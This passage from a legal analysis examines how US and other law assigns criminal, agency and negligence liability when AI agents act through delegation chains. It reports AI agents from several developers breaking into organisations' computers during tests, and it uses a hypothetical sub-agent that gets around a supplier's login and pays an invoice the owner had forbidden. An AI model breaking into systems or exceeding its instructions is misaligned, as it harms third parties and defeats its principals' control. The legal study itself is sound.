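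After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its test records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that some prompts described the models' whole environment as simulated, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. Models from Meta and Google have carried out similar intrusions.

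At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He thought the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The federal innocent-agent statute makes the same substitution, because it covers acts that would be crimes if a person did them directly. But it also requires that the defendant wilfully cause the act, which the substitution doesn't prove.

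Substituting a human employee for the agent works less well in Anthropic's case. If his employer had told him that every target was simulated, the employee could say he didn't know he was entering a real company's computers, at least until he saw signs that they were real. So even a human might not have been guilty.

### Why the federal hacking law is a poor fit

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorization and thereby obtains information. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Johnson found no sign that any human at OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading developer had requested or even suggested the intrusions. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit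 in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he wouldn't seek a CFAA charge for these hacks as the statute now stands.

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* is more optimistic about a prosecution, for two reasons. One is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet and crashed computers. Morris hadn't meant to cause damage, and the program spread without further direction from him. But he had written it to get into other people's computers by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. The case therefore helps a prosecutor only if somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to get into a computer they had no right to enter.

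The other reason is that one part of the CFAA, § 1030(a)(5)(B), mentions recklessness. On this argument, running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a partial connection to the internet could be a reckless disregard of a known risk. That may well describe what OpenAI did, but recklessness alone doesn't satisfy the provision. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and as a result "recklessly causes damage", so the access itself must be intentional.

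Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that the companies can no longer plead ignorance. The first company to have this happen could say it didn't know its models were capable of it, but no company can say so after a third or fourth incident. This argument is persuasive about the risk in general but less so about any particular intrusion. Suppose each run of an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a break-in, and a company makes 100,000 runs. It should expect about ten break-ins, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 22,000. The company is practically certain that at least one run will end in a break-in, even though it is 99.99% sure that any given run won't.

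Car makers likewise know that some of the cars they sell will be in fatal crashes, and nobody calls that knowing homicide. What Kajunju describes seems closer to recklessness, where a court could consider how large the risk was, why the company ran it and what precautions it took. The CFAA's access requirement leaves no room for that inquiry. An executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

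One response is that criminal law has no gap to fill here. It deliberately excuses accidents, and the owner of a trained dog that unexpectedly bites a neighbour usually pays compensation and doesn't go to prison. This response is partly convincing, because someone who arranges a chain of agents in order to stay ignorant can already be guilty through wilful blindness, and people who were merely careless can be sued. It is less convincing when a company knows its agents sometimes break into computers and keeps running them because it benefits from their work. That conduct is worse than an accident, but it doesn't amount to intentional access.

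### Amazon v. Perplexity

A court must also decide who accessed the system. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave an early answer in a case about Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent called the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the Assistant works. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

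Before the browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Yona (2026) explains in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that the district court reasoned that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

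The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and read "whoever" in the CFAA as referring to a person, which in law includes a company. The court called the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, it concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It distinguished *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where it had held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook and had simply assumed that the company itself accessed the site.

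The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the judges worried that if Perplexity were the intruder, ordinary shoppers could be charged with conspiracy or with aiding the offence just for asking the Assistant to find something.

The ruling leaves many questions open. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying it was not creating a new legal regime for agentic AI or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. The court also did not decide whether a company with enough control over an agent might itself be accessing the site. National Law Review adds situations that courts could decide differently, such as when the provider's own servers contact the other site,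 the agent acts without a specific instruction from the user, or the agent circumvents technical barriers. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users if they are the ones who accessed the site. The court said only that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but on September 10 the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon next filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Because the ruling depended on what those servers did, new evidence about them could change the outcome. At a hearing, the district judge indicated that a claim about the acts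 of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On December 1 the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

If C runs on company Z's servers, the invoice chain has several of the features that National Law Review lists. Z's machines contact the portal, nobody told C to go there, and C gets around a login. A court could decide that Z accessed the portal, or it could extend the idea of a tool and decide that the owner accessed it through three pieces of software. Either way, the court would still have to decide whether that party did so *intentionally*. Perplexity's users at least asked for something from Amazon, whereas the owner in version two didn't know there was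 a portal.

### Treating the system's behaviour as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang would use an AI system's observable behaviour as evidence about the humans behind it. They describe their approach, Operational Agency, as a legal fiction, in which a court would analyse the system as if it had some features of an agent without treating it as a person. The court would use how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicts consequences for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A causal graph would then connect the system to its developers, the companies that adapted or deployed it, and its users, so the court could divide the blame among them.

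An investigator looking into C's break-in might find that C tried several ways around the login after the portal refused it, that C wrote in its reasoning that the supplier would probably object, and that Z had given C no rule to stop at a login. The missing rule is useful evidence against Z, because a human at Z either considered such a rule or failed to consider it.

The evidence is much weaker against the owner, because C's persistence can't show whether she was trusting or suspicious. Even for developers, goal-directedness can be a misleading proxy for intent. OpenAI's models apparently pursued a goal by means the company hadn't wanted, so a court that treated their persistence as evidence of what OpenAI wanted would get the company's intent wrong.

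Mukherjee and Chang present their method as a way of evaluating evidence within existing law. That makes it easier for courts to adopt, but it also means the method can't supply a mental state that nobody had. It should help most where someone knew about the risk and the system's complexity hides that knowledge.

They also warn that blame can fall on whichever human was closest to the machine. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In the invoice chain, no human is near the portal, so the nearest identifiable person may be the owner, simply because her name is on the account.

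### Adding up what a company knows

Under the usual US federal rule, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code sets a stricter test for most serious offences, under which the board or a senior manager must have authorised the crime or "recklessly tolerated" it. Both tests require a human who committed an offence. Ohm's comparison is appealing because it would provide an offender, but C is not an employee, and on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning it is a tool.

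Some courts have added up what several employees knew when no single employee was guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank didn't file the reports the law requires for such sums. The appeals court held that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. Under this rule, if one engineer at Z knows that C can defeat logins and another knows that customers use it on suppliers' portals, then Z knows both facts, even if the engineers have never met.

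But knowing separate facts is different from intending an act. The jury in the bank's case also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully, and in deciding this it could consider whether the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government combine what various innocent employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The method also applies only within a single company. X may know what the owner said, and Z may know what C does, but no rule combines their knowledge.

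Much of what Z "knows" may exist only in software. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents now do so much, so quickly, that detailed human supervision is often impossible and companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If a monitoring program flags C's trick with the login and no employee reads the warning, the *Bank of New England* rule doesn't obviously apply, since it counts what employees know. A company that never reads such warnings may be wilfully blind, but only if someone there strongly suspected what they contained.

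### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would change the mental state required for liability. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, would extend parts of the CFAA to cover operators who *knowingly* run an AI agent that *recklessly* causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they *knew or had reason to know* that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences. The bill is not law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation.

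An operator's liability depends heavily on who has to be reckless. In MeriTalk's wording, the agent "recklessly causes" the damage. Software has no awareness of risk that a court could examine in the usual way, so a court might instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been reckless. An operator could then be guilty without having suspected anything, provided she knew she was running an agent. But two days earlier, in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley had written that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", which would require the user to be reckless. That rule is much more defensible because it would punish only people who were aware of the risk.

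The standard for developers is lower. "Had reason to know" covers a company that didn't know but should have, which is essentially negligence. After the intrusions of 2026, any developer of a highly capable model has reason to know that it can hack, so nearly every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Juries routinely decide such questions in civil cases, but here the penalty could include prison, and Murphy has said he wants the heads of big AI companies to face it. Participants at the panel Keith covered warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent did something unlawful, though they noted that some statutes accept recklessness. A supporter of the bill could reply that it punishes developers for failing to use reasonable safeguards, which doesn't require claiming that they intended the hack.

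"Operator" is also hard to apply to a delegation chain. The owner runs A, or at least asks it to work, while Z runs C on its own machines. If the operator is whoever runs the agent that did the damage, it is probably Z. If the term includes everyone who started the work, the owner is an operator of agents she doesn't know exist, and she probably doesn't run them "knowingly".

### The owner and the companies in versions two and three

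In version two the owner never thinks about the portal. She has no purpose, no knowledge and no awareness of a risk, so she isn't guilty under the CFAA or as anyone's accomplice. A prosecutor could at most call her negligent, and failing to foresee that a bookkeeping assistant would lead to a break-in is hardly a gross departure from reasonable care. Under the proposed Act she would not be liable if she herself has to be reckless. If it is enough that C acted as a reckless person would, her best defence is that she knowingly ran only A, not C.

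The companies may be in a worse position in version two. If people at Z had seen C get around logins before and left it running, they were probably reckless. Recklessness still isn't intentional access under the CFAA, so the bill would cover this sort of case. If nobody at Z had any reason to expect the break-in, nobody committed a crime, even though a human who did what C did would have.

Version three is a closer case. The owner had a vague idea of the assistant's methods and thought the chance of a break-in was about even. That isn't practical certainty, so she didn't know it would happen. She probably wasn't wilfully blind either. A vague idea falls short of believing that something is highly probable, and she took no clear step to avoid finding out, though typing "I don't need to know how" might count as one.

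Recklessness fits her much better. She knew of a serious risk of improper access, and saving herself some paperwork doesn't justify taking that risk. She might argue that she pictured something milder than a break-in, such as A pestering a clerk, and the prosecutor would have to prove that her suspicion was more specific than that. But the federal offence of obtaining information requires intentional access, so even a plainly reckless owner would probably be acquitted. The proposed Act would cover her under either reading, if she counts as C's operator and the supplier's costs of dealing with the intrusion count as a loss.

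A small change in her message could make her guilty under existing law. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who was ready to kill the driver if necessary had the intent the statute required, although he hoped he wouldn't have to. The Model Penal Code also treats a conditional purpose as a purpose in most cases. An owner who typed "get around their login if you have to" would have decided on the break-in, subject to a condition, whereas the owner in version three only thought it might happen.

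## When the law treats a sub-agent's act as authorised by the user

A conviction for breaking into the portal would depend on somebody's state of mind, but people can owe money under contracts they have never heard of. If a shopkeeper sends a buyer to an auction to get some decent chairs, she has to pay for whichever chairs he picks, and nobody has to prove that she intended to buy those particular ones. Under agency law, all that matters is whether she gave him authority to buy chairs or led the auctioneer to believe that she had. In a delegation chain, often nobody intended the final act, so a test of authority could settle cases that a test of intent can't.

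### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Under § 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief about what the principal wants. Much of this authority is implied, because principals seldom say how a task should be done. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The boss never mentioned couriers, but the assistant could reasonably believe that speed mattered more than price. The assistant therefore had implied authority, and the boss must reimburse him.

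The owner in version two never mentioned delivery records, but getting a missing one is part of checking invoices, so she has impliedly authorised ordinary ways of doing it, such as phoning the supplier. A reasonable assistant wouldn't infer that she wants anyone to get around a login. In version three, "I don't need to know how" gives the assistant more choice of method, but probably only among lawful ones.

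The phrase could matter more if A had a conflict of interest. Suppose company Y pays company X a commission whenever A picks B. A human agent would need the owner's consent to the commission, and would normally have to tell her the material facts first. Section 8.06 makes an exception for facts she has indicated she doesn't want to know. Her consent must still concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction she could reasonably expect.

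Apparent authority (§ 2.03) depends on the outsider's belief instead, so a private limit doesn't affect it. If a firm gives someone the title of purchasing manager and quietly tells him to spend no more than $5,000, a seller who knows only the title can hold the firm to an $8,000 order. Under § 3.11, apparent authority can continue after the job ends, until outsiders have reason to know it has ended. But an agent can't create apparent authority by making claims about himself. If C told every supplier that it acts for the owner, that alone wouldn't bind her.

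### Approving an act afterwards

A principal can also ratify an act, which means approving it afterwards so that it counts as if she had authorised it from the start (§ 4.01). An owner could ratify even a payment that she had expressly forbidden. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious decision to approve the act, made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

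The same court has applied the doctrine to a chain of companies. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), the plaintiff argued that three lenders and two marketing companies had ratified an unlawful advertising text sent by a business called AC Referral. According to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018), the court held that four of the five could not have ratified it, because AC Referral was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth did have an agency relationship with AC Referral, but it had not ratified the text because it didn't know about the violation or about anything that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. Each extra company in a chain makes both defences easier to establish, since the companies at the top are less likely to have any relationship with the one at the bottom or to hear what it did.

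### When human agents appoint other agents

The traditional rule is *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate). A principal chooses an agent for skill and honesty, so the agent shouldn't hand the principal's affairs to a stranger. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes two exceptions in the Restatement's commentary. An agent may appoint a subagent if the agent reasonably believes, based on something the principal has conveyed, that the principal consents. An agent may also do so in an emergency, when the agent can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests.

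Under Section 3.15, the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and the subagent is also the principal's agent and owes duties directly to the principal. Suppose A, B and C were self-employed bookkeepers, and the owner had agreed that A could bring in help. If C then paid the false invoice, the owner could claim against A, whom she chose and knows how to find, without having to work out which of the three garbled her instruction. A could then claim against B, and B against C.

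An agent who hires someone to work directly for the principal is in a different position. An office manager who hires a clerk for the firm, for example, isn't responsible for the clerk's mistakes merely because he hired him. A bookkeeper in A's position might therefore argue that he had only introduced the owner to B. The owner's best reply would be that she never dealt with B, and that A took B's work and presented it as his own.

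An agent also can't pass on authority he doesn't have. The owner told A to pay nothing, so A could authorise B to check invoices but not to pay them. MasDrift starts from the same principle.

### Where the chain breaks if the agents are software

Section 3.15 of the Restatement defines a subagent as "a person appointed by an agent", where a person is a human, an organisation or another entity that can hold rights and owe duties. According to the Restatement's commentary, quoted by Powell in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a computer program can't act as a principal or an agent and is an instrumentality of whoever uses it. Kleinberger (2011) adds that this holds even when the program serves as an intermediary.

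A therefore can't appoint B in the legal sense, and B can't appoint C. In practice, the owner loses her claim against A. A human bookkeeper in A's place would have to pay for C's mistake, but A has no money and nobody can sue it. The tests for authority are also hard to apply, because they depend on what the agent reasonably believed, and Kolt notes that it is difficult and controversial to say what an AI agent believes.

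One proposal is to make software a legal person. Powell points out that the commentary calls programs instrumentalities only "at present", and argues that its drafters had simple automated programs in mind, not systems that handle unforeseen situations. Powell would recognise such systems as legal persons either directly or through an idea from the law professor Shawn Bayern. A founder would set up a limited liability company, put software in control of it and leave it without human members. The company could then hold money and be sued. But state legislatures could easily close this route, and a company with no money could not compensate the invoice owner.

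The other proposal replaces each program with the company behind it, so that X is the owner's agent, and Y and Z are subagents. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a 2026 conference submission, similarly treats the provider as the agent, with full responsibility for what its software does. It argues that an AI agent cannot be its provider's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it.

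This restores a defendant, but it requires facts that may not exist. X must have agreed to act for the owner, and its terms of service may describe it as a seller of software that promises nothing about results. X also needed her consent to appoint Y, but she may not know that B exists, and nobody at X picked it. Overdue invoices are hardly an emergency that would let X act without her consent, and A could have messaged her. Her consent would have to come from X's terms or from a general understanding that such assistants bring in others. That understanding may well exist among engineers, but perhaps not yet among owners of small firms.

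### Moffatt and Mobley

Courts and tribunals have so far tended to attribute a program's acts to a company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the website, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. Desai and Riedl describe the case as one in which software promised a price that the airline didn't want to offer.

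Air Canada said it would comply, which ended the dispute, but the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, so the case didn't depend on whether the chatbot had authority. The chatbot and the website were both Air Canada's, so nobody had to trace an instruction through other companies.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software rejected his job applications because of his race, age and disability. Workday sells the software to employers and doesn't hire for them. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the federal court in northern California accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. On this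 theory, the agent is Workday, not its software. Fox, Chambers and Hackerott (2024), in *OFCCP Week In Review*, report that Judge Rita Lin drew no distinction between decisions made by AI and by humans. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those based on the software's unequal effects, which don't require proof of intent.

The case is still at an early stage. In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can contest the grouping after both sides exchange evidence. On June 22, 2026, she also allowed claims under California law to continue, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026). Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated.

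If the theory holds, a company that carries out part of a delegated job can be directly liable to outsiders. That would help a supplier with a complaint against Z. The theory is less relevant to the owner, because *Mobley* depends on the word "agent" in discrimination statutes, and the employers chose Workday knowingly.

### Laws on automated contracts

US law on electronic transactions treats software as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 template that every state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing. The official commentary treats these agents, despite their name, as tools of the people who use them. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which anyone may prove with any relevant evidence. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly upholds contracts made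 by electronic agents if their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

Under these laws, a person can't escape a deal just because no human looked at it. But when several companies' programs took part, neither law determines who is bound, because both depend on some other rule to identify that person.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template from the United Nations' trade-law commission, attributes an automated system's actions by whatever procedure the parties to the contract have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The words "for that purpose" could help the invoice owner, who used A to prepare payments and not to make them. But company Z could make the same argument, since it runs C for customers and has no interest of its own in paying these bills.

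Under the Model Law, the other side also can't rely on an action if the person it is attributed to couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. Suppose C signed a ten-year maintenance contract while sorting out an invoice. The supplier could hold the owner to it if the supplier reasonably thought the order was normal, but not if it had good reason to realise that no small firm would want such a contract. Much like apparent authority, the rule depends on what the other party could tell. It has no legal force until a country enacts it.

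### Whose knowledge counts

Some legal questions depend on what a party knew rather than what she authorised. Under § 5.03 of the Restatement, a principal is generally treated as knowing what her agent knows, if it is material to the agent's duties. A subagent is her agent too, so his knowledge can count as hers. Suppose the false invoice in version one listed a new bank account, and C recorded in its reasoning that the account number didn't match the firm's files but paid anyway. If C had been a human bookkeeper, a court could find that the owner was on notice of the fraud, even though nobody had told her. This could make it harder for her to recover from an insurer whose policy excludes losses she knew about.

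Imputation needs an agent who knows something, so it doesn't straightforwardly apply to software. The leading case on what to do instead is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency by algorithm on an exchange that Quoine ran. When a fault at Quoine cut off market prices, B2C2's program used an emergency price and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake. Such a mistake could cancel the contracts if B2C2 had known of it, but no human at B2C2 was watching.

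The court looked to the programmer, Maxime Boonen, reasoning that an algorithm stays within the parameters its programmer sets and generally does only what it was written to do (RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*). According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that the algorithm's offer would only ever be accepted by someone acting under a mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Anything he learned between writing the program and the making of the contract also counts. Boonen had no such knowledge, and by a majority of four the court held Quoine liable for reversing the trades (Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*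 (2020)).

The reasoning depends on the program being deterministic. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* defines a deterministic algorithm as one that gives the same output for the same input by applying rules someone wrote in advance. Nobody wrote a rule for how C should handle a mismatched account number. The engineers who trained its model had never heard of this firm. Someone at company Z wrote C's standing instructions, perhaps without thinking about changed bank details. B's brief was the closest thing C had to such a rule, but B is also software.

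The engineer at Z seems the best candidate, since he set C up for this kind of work and, on the court's timing rule, anything he learned before the payment would count. If customers had already complained that C ignored changed account numbers, Z would find it hard to deny knowing about the problem. Attributing that knowledge to the owner would be harder. Boonen ran B2C2, so the court could easily treat his knowledge as the company's. The engineer doesn't work for the owner, so his knowledge would count as hers only if Z were her agent.

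Lord Mance, dissenting in *Quoine*, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test suits learned models better, because a court can apply it without finding anyone who wrote the rule. It would also be stricter, because the people who run a system couldn't protect themselves by not looking at what it does.

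### Whether agency law is the right model

Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when people rely on AI agents. An agent may know more than the user, have to interpret a vague instruction, serve someone else's interests, or delegate to another agent. On delegation, Kolt asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human user. Desai and Riedl similarly treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers can prevent by other means. They reject applying the law directly to software, because software can't consent to a relationship and doesn't fear penalties.

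Critics object that a model has too many principals, and Cheong, Hua and colleagues make a version of this argument in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*.

1. An agent acts under a principal's control and puts her interests first.
2. Trainers, hosts, developers and users all control what an AI agent does, and the user's wishes don't always prevail.
3. So the user is not the principal in the sense that agency law requires.

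A defender can reply that agents often answer to more than one person. Section 3.16 allows several principals to appoint the same agent. Human bookkeepers also bring their training, their employer's policies and their profession's rules to a client's work, but this doesn't make the college that trained them a principal. Cheong and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, writing that an outsider can try to persuade a human agent, but a provider shapes the AI agent's reasoning itself. They cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Co-principals also normally know about one another, whereas the owner never agreed to share her assistant with an advertiser.

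The objection seems right about loyalty but weaker on authority. A court deciding whether the owner authorised a payment needs to know what she told A and what the bank had reason to believe, but not who trained the model. Treating the provider as the agent, instead of the program, also answers much of the objection, since a company can be an agent however many suppliers contributed to its product. But in a chain of three companies, each provider has its own interests, and the owner may have a contract with only one.

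If the law treats software as a mere tool, whatever the software does may count as its user's act, because a tool, unlike an agent, has no authority to exceed. Critics of the agency analogy tend to overlook this risk, and an article in Communications of the ACM argues that recognising sophisticated programs as legal agents would protect their users from it.

The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes in an earlier draft of Kolt (2025), warns that companies could escape liability by not controlling their programs, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt responds that the Restatement also makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A company that deliberately left its program unsupervised would therefore create evidence of its own carelessness.

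### The false payment in version one

The owner told A to pay nothing before she approved, so A had no actual authority to pay and couldn't give any to B. C probably had no actual authority either, though its position is less clear. Its brief told it to clear the overdue invoices, and a human in C's place might reasonably have believed that the owner wanted them paid. But § 2.01 requires a belief based on what the principal has conveyed, and the owner had conveyed that nothing was to be paid without her approval.

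Even so, the bank may not have to return the money. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most business transfers in the United States, a payment order is the customer's if she authorised it or if agency law binds her to it. Even an unauthorised order can count as hers if the bank accepted it in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that she had agreed to. C had working access to the firm's account, and the bank had no way of knowing about her limit. Between her and the bank, she would probably bear the loss, though not because she intended or allowed the payment.

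The fraudster has no right to keep the money because he knew the invoice was false, but the honest suppliers can keep what the user owed them. Whether any of the companies must compensate her for her loss depends on how a court interprets the chain of delegation.

| How a court sees A, B and C | Was the payment within the authority she gave? | Who answers to her under agency law |
|---|---|---|
| As legal agents themselves | No | A, which has nothing to pay with |
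| As the means by which X, Y and Z act for her | No | X, including for Y and Z, if it agreed to act for her and could appoint them |
| As her own tools | The question hardly arises, and the payment is probably hers | Nobody, so she needs a claim in contract or for a defective product |

X would prefer the last reading, and the Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's assistant as a tool gives it some support. But that case concerned who had accessed a website, and the user had asked for what the tool did. Here, X marketed A as an assistant that follows instructions, and A either failed to pass on the owner's instruction or passed it to an agent that dropped it.

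She could also ratify the payments by how she responds afterwards. If A reports only that the invoices are "ready" and she thanks it, she hasn't ratified anything, because she doesn't know about the payments. If she then sees the bank statement, realises what happened and tells X that she is happy with the result, she may well have ratified the payments she knows about. Under § 4.07 of the Restatement she can't ratify only part of a single transaction, but each invoice looks like a separate transaction. She could therefore accept the payments to the real suppliers and still reject the one to the fraudster, if she says so promptly.

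## Whether harm at the end of a long chain is foreseeable

If a court treats A, B and C as the owner's own tools, she bears the loss from the false payment in version one unless she has some other claim. The supplier in version two has no contract with the companies whose agents got into its portal. The owner and the supplier could both sue the companies for negligence, which requires neither intent nor authority. But the law doesn't expect people to guard against harm that a reasonable person wouldn't have anticipated, so the companies will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what an agent several steps away would do.

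### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

A claimant in an American court must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was both the cause in fact and the "proximate" cause of her harm, and that she suffered an injury. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts consider foreseeability when assessing duty, breach and proximate cause.

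The judge decides whether the defendant had a duty to take care toward people in the claimant's position. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this stage, but most state courts do. The jury usually decides whether the defendant breached that duty. It asks whether a reasonable person would have taken more care, given how likely and how serious the harm looked beforehand. The jury also decides proximate cause, which lawyers in England and Singapore call remoteness. This requirement limits liability to injuries of the same general kind as the danger the defendant created.

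Harm can be foreseeable and still improbable. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman on the road outside a cricket ground. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that the club could foresee such an accident but held that it was not negligent because the risk was so small.

Foreseeability also differs from intent, since an owner can be negligent about a danger that never occurred to her. It differs from causation in fact too, which usually requires only that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's act. The break-in wouldn't have happened if the owner hadn't made her request, or if the supplier had emailed the delivery record, but neither fact shows that anyone should have foreseen it.

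English law sometimes relaxes even this test. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce saw no reason in principle why a claimant couldn't rely on a defendant's "material contribution" when several parties' carelessness contributed to one harm but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. That could matter if A had weakened the owner's limit and B had then dropped what was left of it. The statement doesn't bind courts, though judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements.

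### How generally to describe the harm

Whether an accident was foreseeable often depends on how one describes it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package out of the passenger's arms. The package contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone so far off. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to everyone and that a jury should decide whether an injury was too remote. The accident was foreseeable if described as a careless guard hurting somebody on a platform, but not if described as fireworks hurting a woman well away from the train.

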